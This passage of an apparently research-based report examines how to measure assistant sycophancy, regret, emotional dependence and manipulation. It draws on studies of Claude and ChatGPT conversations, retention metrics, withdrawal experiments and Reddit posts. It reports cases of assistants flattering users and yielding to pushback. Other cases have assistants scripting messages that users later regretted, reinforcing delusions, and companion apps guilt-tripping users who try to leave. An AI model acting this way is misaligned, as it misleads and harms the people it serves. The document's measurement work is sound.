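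Users also let many errors pass. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an earlier sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which annotators marked 48 chatbot errors but only 11 cases of corrective feedback from users. People may react differently to modern assistants. These users could have seen many of the errors on the screen, whereas users have much less to react to when advice sounds good and fails a week later.

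Automatic detection adds its own errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from the two collections, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, look for feedback in the same messages. Of the messages it flagged, 61.1% contained feedback (its precision), but it found only 35.9% of the messages that did (its recall). For every 100 real cases, it would therefore flag about 59 messages, about 36 of them correctly. The detector that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, which ran on a different model, overcounted. It reported 134 cases in conversations where they had found 101, and only 58 of its reports were correct.

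The definition of feedback matters at least as much. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user messages. Their labels include requests for missing detail, which many people would consider a normal part of a conversation. A company could therefore publish a high or low feedback rate for the same chats, depending on its labels.

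Dissatisfaction was also harder to recognise than satisfaction. *WildFeedback* compared GPT-4 with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, and human annotators did about as well as GPT-4.

Even a short phrase can have different meanings in different schemes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give "Are you sure?" as an example of asking for clarification. Sharma and colleagues' instructions for *Who's in Charge?* treat the same words as user pushback. They also found a group of Claude users who asked it repeatedly because they could not stop seeking reassurance. A regret or pushback detector that works from single messages would put all three uses in one category.

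Praise can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that user messages just before positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, some users praised models for answering improper requests instead of refusing. Some users in the LMSYS chats who were trying to talk a model out of its safety rules used praise to encourage it to go further. Treating praise as proof of a good reply would therefore sometimes reward a model for giving in.

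### Regret over actions and continued belief in falsehoods

The best evidence on regret comes from Sharma and colleagues' sample of about 1.5 million Claude conversations. When a conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, they used another classifier to look for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred.

| Kind of harm | Share of all conversations | 95% interval | Approximate number in the sample |
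|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted action | 0.018% | 0.016–0.021% | 270 |
| Distorted belief | 0.048% | 0.045–0.052% | 720 |
| Distorted value judgement | None detected | Not given | 0 |

These intervals account only for sampling error, and the classifier's own errors could be larger. The researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with them on a handful of real examples of distorted action and belief. They argue that if the classifier were prone to false alarms, they would have seen many while searching for those examples. That makes a very high rate of false alarms unlikely, but a third of the 270 cases, say, could still be wrong. The researchers had no confirmed example of distorted value judgements, so the zero for that category is not informative.

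In the typical case of distorted action, a user sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had written or coached, and regretted it. Clio's summary of about 50 such cases illustrates what users wrote afterwards with "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". Some recipients blocked the sender, and some quarrels got worse.

A summary of about 50 cases of distorted beliefs describes users who came to believe in coordinated surveillance, vast frauds or someone's hidden love for them. They thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some went on to end relationships or send confrontational messages. The summary also mentions financial losses, legal trouble and isolation, but most of the users still held their beliefs.

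The contrast makes sense because someone who sends a message can learn from the reply that it was a mistake. Someone who believes in a conspiracy can explain away the same kind of evidence. If they think a relative is spying on them, for example, they can dismiss the relative's denial as what a spy would say.

Part of the contrast comes from the definitions, however, because the classifier used regret as one sign of a distorted action. Someone who sent Claude's message, felt ashamed and said nothing would probably not be among the 270. The study therefore cannot show what share of people regret sending such messages, but it does show that counting only regret would miss most of the larger group.

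Silence within a conversation is therefore not reassuring, because it has causes besides satisfaction. Some users don't know that they were misled. Others know but blame themselves, or complain to a friend or a regulator instead of the assistant. Some tell the assistant in a new chat, which Sharma and colleagues could not connect to the old one because they examined each conversation separately. For these reasons, they consider their rates likely lower bounds. They are right if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms, which is plausible, but their validation set is too small to confirm it.

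### Users who push back

Users rarely pushed back in the groups of conversations where they handed moral judgements over to Claude. They pushed back somewhat more often in the groups where Claude was making decisions or writing messages for them. Users with distorted beliefs rarely tried to test those beliefs against reality.

The rating system partly guarantees that users in risky conversations will appear unusually passive. Part of the definition of severe reality distortion potential is that the user "rarely if at all pushes back", and the instructions treat repeated objections as a reason for a lower rating on all three scales. If two users received the same terrible reply, the one who argued with it would be more likely to be left out of the severe group. A fair test would select conversations only by what Claude said and then count the objections.

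Other evidence suggests that users rarely object when they most need to. Signs of realised harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it, and people who write "you know better than me" are unlikely to argue.

Users who push back may want opposite things. In one group of conversations about marriages, Claude declared spouses abusive after hearing only one side. Some users then added context in the spouse's defence or admitted to mixed feelings, and Claude typically told them they were playing down the abuse. In another group, about medical conspiracy theories and home-made treatments, Claude began cautiously but dropped its caution after users objected. A combined count of these objections would have no clear meaning, because users in the marriage chats were resisting Claude's verdict while those in the medical chats were demanding a more agreeable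 one.

An analyst who looked only at chats where users object would also miss many sycophantic conversations. In Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back, but they did so in only about 16% of guidance chats, judging by the study's figures for relationships and other subjects. On those numbers, nearly three-quarters of the sycophantic conversations contained no pushback.

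### When Claude pushes back and when it yields

Pushback from the assistant is useful evidence because it does not depend on the user noticing a problem. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) analysed 131,484 emotional or personal conversations from April 2025. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of chats involving coaching, counselling, companionship or advice about other people. It usually did so for safety, such as when a user wanted dangerous weight-loss advice or talked about self-harm.

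The low rate could mean that Claude was too agreeable, or that most people were asking for reasonable things. Anthropic sees both a benefit, since people can discuss painful subjects without fear of judgement, and a risk of "endless empathy" that no human relationship could match. Users' language also became slightly more positive during these chats. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude does not make bad moods worse, but successful flattery would produce the same trend.

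The rate also combines refusals with disagreement. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the classifier counted any chat in which Claude pushed back against or refused to comply with something the user said or requested. A chat in which Claude declined to give a medical diagnosis could count, even if Claude never told the user that they might be wrong about their sister. The share of chats with frank disagreement is therefore probably well below 10%.

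Human raters agreed with the classifier on 89.8% of the conversations they checked, but that figure is less impressive when most answers are "no". If both answered "yes" 10% of the time, they would agree by chance in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be (0.898 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.43. If both answered "yes" 30% of the time, it would be about 0.76. The checked chats came from users who had sent feedback or reported a bug, so pushback may have been more common there, but the appendix does not include its frequency.

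*Values in the Wild* (2025) gives a similar picture across a wider range of Claude conversations. Claude strongly supported the user's expressed values in 28.2% of conversations, reframed them in 6.6%, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Strong resistance was most typical when users endorsed rule-breaking or moral nihilism. Reframing was most typical in conversations about mental health and relationships, where a user might value honesty or physical attractiveness and Claude would respond with emotional validation. Claude therefore did more than echo users in these conversations, though offering validation is not the same as questioning their account.

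These studies measure how often Claude resists, but not whether it holds its position afterwards. The sycophancy rate in the 2026 study comes closer to measuring that, but it counts yielding together with other faults, such as excessive praise.

A better measure would be how often Claude reverses a frank assessment when the user objects without adding any new facts. Claude should change its mind if it called a user's texts "clingy" and then learns they were replies to an emergency, but not if the user only repeats that it is wrong. This reversal rate doesn't depend on the user feeling regret, so it can detect flattery that the user enjoyed.

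The grader for such a measure should judge the answer both with and without the user's objection. In the LMSYS chats, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare the reply that users had criticised with the one that followed. The reward model scored the later reply higher 58% of the time when the criticism was included, but only 25% of the time when it was left out. Many later replies were probably fragments that made sense only as a response to the criticism, so the 25% figure doesn't prove that the models got worse. But the gap shows that a grader's verdict can depend heavily on whether it is shown the criticism.

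### A usable regret indicator

Regret can still be a useful signal if the company defines it before looking at the results. A suitable unit for counting it is the advice episode, meaning one decision on which the assistant recommended, endorsed or scripted an action, however many messages it took. Counting by conversation works less well because longer conversations give users more chances to complain. In Liu and colleagues' WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 user messages they labelled from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback.

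| Part of the indicator | Rule |
|---|---|
| Numerator | Episodes after which the user says they followed the advice and wishes they had not |
| Denominator | All advice episodes whose user sent at least one later message, on any subject, within the window |
| Time window | 30 days from the advice, with no result published until every episode has had its 30 days |
| Comparison | Users whom the company assigned at random to the old or the new release |

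The regret rate's denominator leaves out users who never returned, since they had no chance to report regret to the assistant. But disappointed users may be the ones who leave, so the company should publish the share who returned next to the regret rate. The fixed 30-day window stops a new release from looking good just because its advice has had less time to fail. Thirty days suits advice about messaging an ex better than advice about changing careers, which needs a longer window.

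Linking a complaint to the advice it concerns takes four steps.

1. A classifier looks for regret markers in each new message.
2. When it finds one, a program searches that account's advice episodes from the previous 30 days for those closest in meaning.
3. A language model reads the best matches and decides whether the user is talking about one of them, and whether the assistant had recommended the action or warned against it.
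4. If the assistant had recommended it, the system adds one to the count for the release that gave the advice, then deletes the link.

The system won't be able to link some complaints to earlier advice, for example because the user wrote only "well, that was a disaster" or deleted the original chat. Suppose 200,000 eligible episodes produce 500 regret messages, each from a different episode, and the system links 350 of them to the assistant's advice. The regret rate is then 0.175%, but it could be as high as 0.25% if the other 150 also concerned the assistant's advice. The company should publish both numbers.

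Linking also reduces privacy somewhat, because the system has to connect chats from one account for a month. It needs to keep only a short description of each decision, and no analyst has to see which chats are connected. Reviewers could measure how many complaints the system misses by reading all the later chats of a few thousand consenting users, including the chats in which the software found nothing.

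Detection accuracy needs a separate check in each language. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left non-English chats out of their manual count, and Sharma and colleagues tested their main classifiers against human ratings only in English. If 0.5% of users in each language express regret, but a company's software recognises 60% of these cases in English and 30% in Korean, the company would report 0.30% for English and 0.15% for Korean. It might then conclude that its Korean advice was twice as good.

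Native speakers should label real messages in each language, flagged and unflagged, so that the company can correct each rate for the cases the software misses. Translating a list of English phrases would not be enough, because people also express regret through jokes, reproaches and understatement. The company should also publish the rates by language, because an influx of Korean users would lower the overall rate even if nobody's experience had changed.

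### A flattering release with fewer complaints

Even a well-designed indicator can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a company compares two releases, each with 100,000 eligible advice episodes from different users. Some of these users ask about a brother who hasn't repaid a loan. Both releases sometimes encourage the user to send an angry message that would have been better left unsent. The new release does this more often, and also assures the user that the brother is selfish and that any decent person would be furious.

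When the brother stops replying, a user of the old release may decide that the message was a mistake, while a user of the new one is more likely to see the silence as proof that the assistant was right about the brother.

| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Users who act on bad advice | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Those who later blame the advice | 1,000 (50%) | 750 (25%) |
| Those who tell the assistant | 400 (40%) | 300 (40%) |
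| Complaints that the software detects and links | 240 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Regret rate | 0.24% | 0.18% |

Harm has risen by half, and the regret rate has fallen by a quarter. The difference of 60 complaints is about three times its standard error, so the company would be unlikely to dismiss it as chance. The rate fell because the probability that a harmed user produces a detected complaint dropped by half, from 12% to 6%. When harm rises by half, any drop of more than a third in that probability lowers the regret rate.

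Pushback during the conversation can also fall simply because the assistant disagrees with users less often. If the old release disagrees with users in 20% of chats and 40% of those users object, the company sees objections to disagreement in 8% of chats. If the new release disagrees in only 10% of chats and the same share of users object, the figure drops to 4%.

The company could detect the problem by grading a random sample of replies from both releases and comparing their reversal rates. It could also ask users what happened afterward instead of whether the advice was good. A user who still thinks the angry message was justified would say the advice was good, but could truthfully answer that they and their brother no longer speak. Some of those rifts would have happened anyway, which is why the random assignment matters.

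A rise in regret is just as ambiguous. A franker release might help people recognise that advice from an earlier version had misled them, and they might say so. Linking each complaint to the release that gave the advice avoids blaming the new release, but the old one would then appear to have become worse after it was replaced. In Sharma and colleagues' data from rated conversations, signs of realised harm became more common in the summer of 2025 and then less common towards the end of the period. The data cannot show whether the later fall means that fewer people were being harmed or that fewer were saying so.

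## Dependence and unusual patterns of return

Companies already have records of when users come back and how long they stay, including users who are happy with a flattering assistant and never complain. But someone who finds an assistant useful and someone who can't stop using it may leave almost identical records.

### Frequent use, habit, attachment and dependence

A translator who opens an assistant forty times a day for work is a frequent user. The assistant has become a habit if she opens it without thinking, so that using it today makes her more likely to use it tomorrow. She is attached to it if she would miss this particular assistant even with an equally capable replacement. She is dependent if she finds it hard to cut down, or if the assistant displaces her own judgement or other support. Someone who uses an assistant rarely can also be dependent, since she might consult it only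 about her marriage and still feel unable to make any decision about the marriage alone.

*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviews 51 peer-reviewed publications and makes similar distinctions, reserving "dependence" for cases with impaired control or harm to daily life. Only 22 of the publications were first-hand studies of users' experiences or of what accompanies heavy use, and Yan rated none of them as strong causal evidence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness*, a study of older adults, notes that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions.

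Psychologists also define attachment more strictly than people do in everyday speech. In the classic theory, a person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review that assessed 12 studies of robots and chatbots against such definitions. The review team, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. One of the 12 studies had mixed findings. Among student users of Replika, an AI companion app, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot.

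The review is not exhaustive, and the team's original search records no longer exist. Some users may be addicted despite the weak evidence in 12 studies. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* is more supportive of the idea of addiction, and compares users' grief and anger after Replika removed its erotic role-play to withdrawal. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) argues that the addiction label requires convincing evidence of impaired control, distress and harm to daily functioning, which research on ChatGPT had not provided. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis, although some researchers have adapted criteria from the American psychiatric manual.

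A company can act without settling this argument. If many users have tried to cut down and failed, that is worth knowing whatever psychiatrists call it. Such failures would not prove manipulation, because people can also come to depend on an assistant that has always been frank. The evidence would be stronger if dependence were more common among users randomly assigned to a more sycophantic model.

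### Why retention misleads

Suppose two assistants each had 100 users last week, and 70 of them came back this week.

| Reason for returning | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| The user had something they wanted to do | 65 | 45 |
| The user had meant to stay away | 5 | 25 |
| Retention | 70% | 70% |

Retention is identical, but B has five times as many users who came back against their own intentions. If B's developers helped 15 of those 25 people stay away, retention would fall to 55%, and anyone judging the change by retention would call it a failure. This matters because return rates reportedly counted in favour of the flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025.

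Developers can also raise retention by making it unpleasant to leave. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes an audit of five major AI companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users signalled that they were about to leave. Some replies made the user feel guilty, and others implied that the user wasn't free to end the conversation. Companion apps sell a relationship, so the finding may not apply to general assistants, but retention metrics rise whether users stay out of guilt or interest.

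Bad answers can also make users return more often. Someone who gets a broken spreadsheet formula may come back twice that afternoon, when a formula that worked the first time would have given them no reason to return.

### Patterns that reveal more than retention

Some patterns of use are closer to what dependence means, though each has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Why it could indicate dependence | Innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
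|---|---|---|---|
| A few people account for most emotional conversations | These people may rely on the assistant for support | They are having a bad month, or writing fiction | Whether the same people stay in the group for months |
| Sessions lengthen while the number of tasks stays the same | The user may keep seeking reassurance after getting an answer | The tasks are harder, or the user has switched to voice | Whether later messages add information or repeat the question |
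| The user returns after saying they would stop | They may have lost control over their use | They changed their mind, or came back for something else | Whether they return to the subject they meant to drop |
| The user is distressed at reaching a usage limit | They may feel unable to cope without the assistant | They have a deadline | Whether they are upset about unfinished work or about being alone |

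The most informative pattern is probably when users return to a subject after saying they will stop, because they have set the standard themselves. A classifier could look for statements such as "I'm going to stop asking you about him", and a program could check whether the same account raises the subject again within two weeks. Suppose 1,000 users make such a statement, and in that time 200 raise the subject again and another 400 return only for unrelated tasks. The relevant rate is 20%, but a company that counted every return would report 60%.

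Even the 20% needs a comparison, since people break all sorts of resolutions. The company could calculate the same rate for users who say they will stop asking for dinner ideas. The measure would still miss people who try to stop without saying so, and it would count someone who moved to a rival chatbot as a success.

### OpenAI's study of heavy ChatGPT users

The largest published study of emotional use on ChatGPT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked for the first of these patterns. The researchers analysed more than 3 million conversations from late 2024 without any person reading them. They studied Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to encourage emotional use.

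The researchers identified the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day, repeated this on later days, and followed everyone who ever made the list as a group of power users. For comparison, they drew a random sample of other voice mode users.

A language model then applied 25 classifiers to transcripts of the voice conversations. Five broad classifiers tested for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The other 20 tested for specific cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling someone "honey", and ran only when a related broad classifier had found a match. A single cue anywhere in a conversation counted, so long conversations are more likely to be false positives.

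Power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, in some cases more than twice as often. A closer analysis covered about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered them rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations.

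Averages can hide a group like this. Suppose 90% of users show signs of dependence in 1% of their conversations, and the other 10% show them in 30%. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the average is 3.9%, a rate that no user actually has, and the smaller group accounts for 77% of the flagged conversations.

The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the users who ranked highest for pet names may not be the ones who ranked highest for dependence. The 6,000 users were also unusually heavy users of the voice feature. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did, so the figures are weak evidence about people who type.

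A survey gave the classifiers some support. Among about 400 respondents who mostly spoke English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. But the survey also suggests that heavy use is a poor measure of emotional reliance. Across all 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely than the comparison group to call ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of each group did. The survey appeared as a pop-up on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many voice users never had a chance to answer.

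Phang and colleagues also tracked power users for up to three months. For most of them, emotional cues held steady or became less common, but a small group showed more over time. Some of the decline may be an artefact of how people entered the study, because someone who joined on an unusually intense day would tend to return to their normal behaviour whatever ChatGPT did.

The team does not claim that ChatGPT caused any of these changes, because it knew nothing about what else was happening in users' lives. OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised trial alongside the study to investigate cause and effect.

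### OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Its definition of emotional reliance covers exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to dependence. ChatGPT was widely reported to have 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

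OpenAI acknowledges that its counts include some false alarms but gives no error rate for this estimate. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, false alarms would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%.

The two percentages leave open how large a part attachment plays in these people's use, because that depends on how many messages they send. If flagged users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows signs of attachment. If they send ten times as many, about one in 50 does. In the second case, a flagged user may mostly use ChatGPT for work and occasionally tell it that it understands them better than their friends do.

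A weekly figure also can't show whether the signs last. If the same people show them every week, 0.15% of users are affected over a year. If different people show them every week, with no repeats, the yearly total is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8% of a stable user base, but each person shows the signs for only one week. The first case would look much more like dependence. OpenAI could help readers tell the two cases apart by publishing the share of flagged users who are flagged again a month later.

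OpenAI also estimated that a recent update had reduced replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80% in live traffic. The estimate covers only ChatGPT's replies, so users could still be just as dependent. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a user who prefers talking to AI that it is there to add to the good things people give them. It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier, which could help the user reflect or simply keep them talking.

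OpenAI has since reported growth in users but no new estimate of reliance. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate of reliance were still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people, but the model and its users had both changed by then. The card for GPT‑5.6 discusses how the model replies but also gives no rate of reliance among users.

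### Reliance in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al.), which draws on Anthropic's data, rates reliance separately from attachment. It rates reliance as mild when a user habitually checks with Claude but copes without it, moderate when the user has difficulty functioning without it, and severe when the user cannot get through the day without it.

The team grouped 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance into 70 clusters. Nearly all the clusters involved intensive use for support, and compulsive use was also common. Many users dismissed other sources of help or said that only Claude understood them. A smaller group asked permission for routine activities. In one cluster summary, users ask whether to shower or eat first. They also show two of the more telling patterns, as they worry about message limits and lost conversations and keep coming back after saying they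 would act on their own.

About 25% of the conversations came from users with collapsed support, whose other help was absent, estranged or rejected. Most users had partial support, with some people to turn to but gaps that Claude filled, and a smaller group had robust support. These figures are approximate, like the team's other cluster figures, and one person who returned every day could account for several conversations.

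Distress alone does not seem to explain the 25%. Robust support was more common than collapsed support in conversations with moderately or severely vulnerable users, but less common in the reliance conversations. However, the definition of severe reliance mentions support collapse, so the two are partly linked by definition.

It is also unclear whether users' isolation or their reliance on Claude came first. Someone with little family support may have turned to Claude because nobody else would listen, or may have stopped calling their family because Claude was easier to talk to. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, an article from a Finnish research institute, offers some support for the first explanation. It reports that many of 18 interviewees had turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Sharma and colleagues examined each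 conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user's support had shrunk over time. A company could follow consenting users for several months and check whether their mentions of friends and relatives become rarer before or after heavy use begins.

### When the model suddenly changes

Sometimes a company changes an assistant overnight for everyone. This natural experiment lets researchers compare users' behaviour before and after the change. Users did not choose the timing, so a sharp shift in their behaviour is unlikely to come from gradual changes in their own lives.

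Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* describes a study of two such product changes by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT‑5, which many users found colder. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each change.

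| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

People also expressed sadness and anger about loss more often, and wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. The mental health figures come from words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", so they are not diagnoses.

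These percentages describe posts, and the people who post can change from one month to the next. If a forum had 1,000 ChatGPT posts before the update, 200 of them negative, the negative share would be 20%. If negative posts then rose to 394 and the number of other posts stayed at 800, the share would rise to 33%. That could happen because twice as many people were unhappy, or because the same unhappy people posted twice as often. De Freitas also notes that Reddit users choose to be there and are more likely to be heavy users, though he expects the average person to react in the same direction.

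The grief some people felt at losing an assistant is good evidence that they were attached to it but poor evidence that it manipulated them, because people also grieve for friends who were always honest with them. Whether an assistant manipulated someone depends on how it won their attachment, and losing it would hurt much the same either way.

This is especially hard to determine with GPT‑5, which OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes as less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. People who missed GPT‑4o may therefore have missed its flattery, its patience, or both. Some had also lost a tool they relied on. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports a study of posts from the campaign to bring GPT‑4o back. About 13% of the posts mentioned depending on the model for work and similar tasks,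 and about 27% showed attachment to it as a companion.

How long distress lasts might be more informative than the first reaction. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes separating an understandable response to loss from lasting difficulty in adapting, where distress continues or interferes with daily life. It presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome. Posts covering only the 30 days after an update could not test it well.

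OpenAI could learn more from the same event by using its logs to grade how sycophantic GPT‑4o had been towards each user, then comparing how often people sought reassurance before and after the change. Suppose the most flattered users went from ten reassurance-seeking chats a month to six, while the least flattered went from ten to nine. The extra drop of three chats would suggest that flattery had been drawing people back, provided both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is a large assumption, because GPT‑5 differed in many ways and the most flattered users may have cared more about all of them. The result also would not show whether those users objected to the flattery on reflection.

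### Taking the assistant away for a while

Economists have faced the same problem with social media, which people might use heavily either because they value it or because they feel compelled to. Companies could adapt the economists' experimental method to assistants.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left reported higher well-being but knew less about the news. Afterwards, they used Facebook less and placed a lower monetary value on it than people who had stayed.

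Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, separated habit from lack of self-control. They paid some participants to cut down for a limited period, and use stayed lower after the payments stopped, as one would expect if using social media today makes people want it more tomorrow. They also let some participants set limits on their own future use, and those participants used social media substantially less. Someone who is content with their use has little reason to restrict it in advance. The team estimated, using a model fitted to these results, that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

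A company could randomly assign consenting users of an assistant to go a month without it, use a tool for setting limits, or carry on as usual. It could then survey everyone a few weeks after the month ended.

| Measure | If the assistant is mainly useful | If it is mainly hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| During the month without it | Tasks take longer or go worse | Early discomfort fades, and other activities or people fill the time |
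| Payment demanded for another month without it | About the same as before, or higher | Lower than before |
| Use of the limit tool | Few people set limits that affect them | Many set limits below their current use |
| Survey some weeks later | Users wanted the access they had lost | Users wish they had cut down sooner |

The limit tool would give the most direct estimate. Suppose users without the tool average 20 personal-advice chats a week and users with it average 15. Users would then prevent about a quarter of these chats if they could decide in advance. If the tool reduced coding chats only from 20 to 19, the company would have good reason to think the problem lay in personal advice rather than the whole product.

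Low interest in limits would be less reassuring, because *Digital Addiction* also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Researchers could detect some of this by asking users in the delayed survey how much they had expected to use the assistant, then comparing the answers with the logs. They should also ask whether the assistant had replaced someone the user would have preferred to talk to. Some people would set limits for reasons unrelated to compulsion. A student, for example, might want to practise writing essays unaided.

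In one respect, it is harder to take an assistant away from participants than to take away Facebook. Someone locked out of ChatGPT can open Claude or Gemini within a minute, but someone whose friends are all on Facebook can't easily replace it. The researchers would need participants' permission to track their use of other assistants too, or they might mistake switching assistants for no longer using them.

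Withdrawing the assistant could also hurt the people the experiment is meant to help. A user whose support has collapsed should not be randomly assigned to lose their only regular conversation for a month. A milder version could pause only casual personal chats, leaving the assistant available for work and urgent help, or could last a weekend. Phang and colleagues hold that platforms should inform users about any experiment on emotional well-being and let them opt in. They are right, though the people most reluctant to lose the assistant will be the least likely to volunteer.

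It is also hard to find enough dependent users to study. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, a random sample of 10,000 volunteers would contain about 15 of them, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The company could invite users its classifiers had already flagged, but the invitation would reveal a sensitive judgement to them and to anyone else who read their email.

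## Complaints, donated chats and surveys from outside the companies

People whom a company would struggle to recruit for an experiment sometimes come forward on their own. They post on forums, give their chats to researchers, complain to a regulator or sue. Outsiders can study these posts, chats, complaints and lawsuits without the company's logs, but each source leaves some people out.

| Source | What outsiders can see | Who is missing |
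|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Flattery that users noticed, and what they did about it | People who never noticed, or who don't post |
| Donated chats | Whole conversations, including the assistant's replies | People who still believe what the assistant told them |
| Medical records | Cases that a doctor connected with a chatbot | People who saw no doctor, or whose doctor didn't ask |
| Population surveys | How many people ask chatbots for personal help | Children, if the survey covers only adults |
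| Complaints to regulators | What went wrong, in the user's own words | People who are ashamed or don't know where to complain |
| Lawsuits | Detailed histories and sometimes internal documents | People whose losses are too small to sue over |

### How Reddit users notice flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members that OpenAI does not run. Many users don't know the word "sycophancy", so the researchers searched for 73 related terms taken from research papers. They kept 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments, written by 54,014 users between July and December 2025. They read selected discussions closely, labelled them with 138 initial codes, and grouped the codes into themes such as harmless flattery, addiction and custom prompts.

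Users had devised their own tests. Some looked for stock praise at the start of a reply. Others asked about things they already knew, and one startup founder pitched deliberately weak business ideas, which ChatGPT endorsed every time. Some asked Claude or Gemini the same question, or asked ChatGPT twice in different words to see whether the answer changed with the wording.

Many users who noticed the flattery told ChatGPT in its settings to challenge them, or learned to ask questions without hinting at the answer they wanted. Others skipped over the compliments, moved to another assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. ChatGPT's praise convinced one user that a project would succeed, but the user abandoned the project after realising that the praise meant little. Some users valued the validation, especially those dealing with trauma or isolation.

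The team estimated how common each theme was by counting words associated with it. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 10.0% expressed positive ones. Custom prompts accounted for 8.0% and addiction for 1.4%. The team had built the collection by searching for flattery, so the percentages do not measure how many ChatGPT users encounter it. Counting words can also misclassify sarcasm as praise, and some of the positive feeling may be a reaction to the loss of GPT‑4o.

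Individual posts can mislead too. The startup founder also appears among the users who changed their settings and those who switched to Grok, a rival assistant, so one person illustrates three findings. Another user remembered the April release of GPT‑4o as objective and said the flattery began after May, although the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery came out in April. The forum is a good place to learn how people notice flattery, but the most effective flattery would seldom be reported there.

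### Chats from 19 people with delusions

Donated chats can come from people who noticed nothing wrong at the time. KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025 and came to believe that he and the chatbot had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He tried to warn the American and Canadian authorities. He gave up the belief only after Google's Gemini told him it wasn't possible.

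For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chats from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a survey that the team advertised on social media, through public announcements and by word of mouth. Journalists referred others, and the rest came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. The team left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no signs of delusion.

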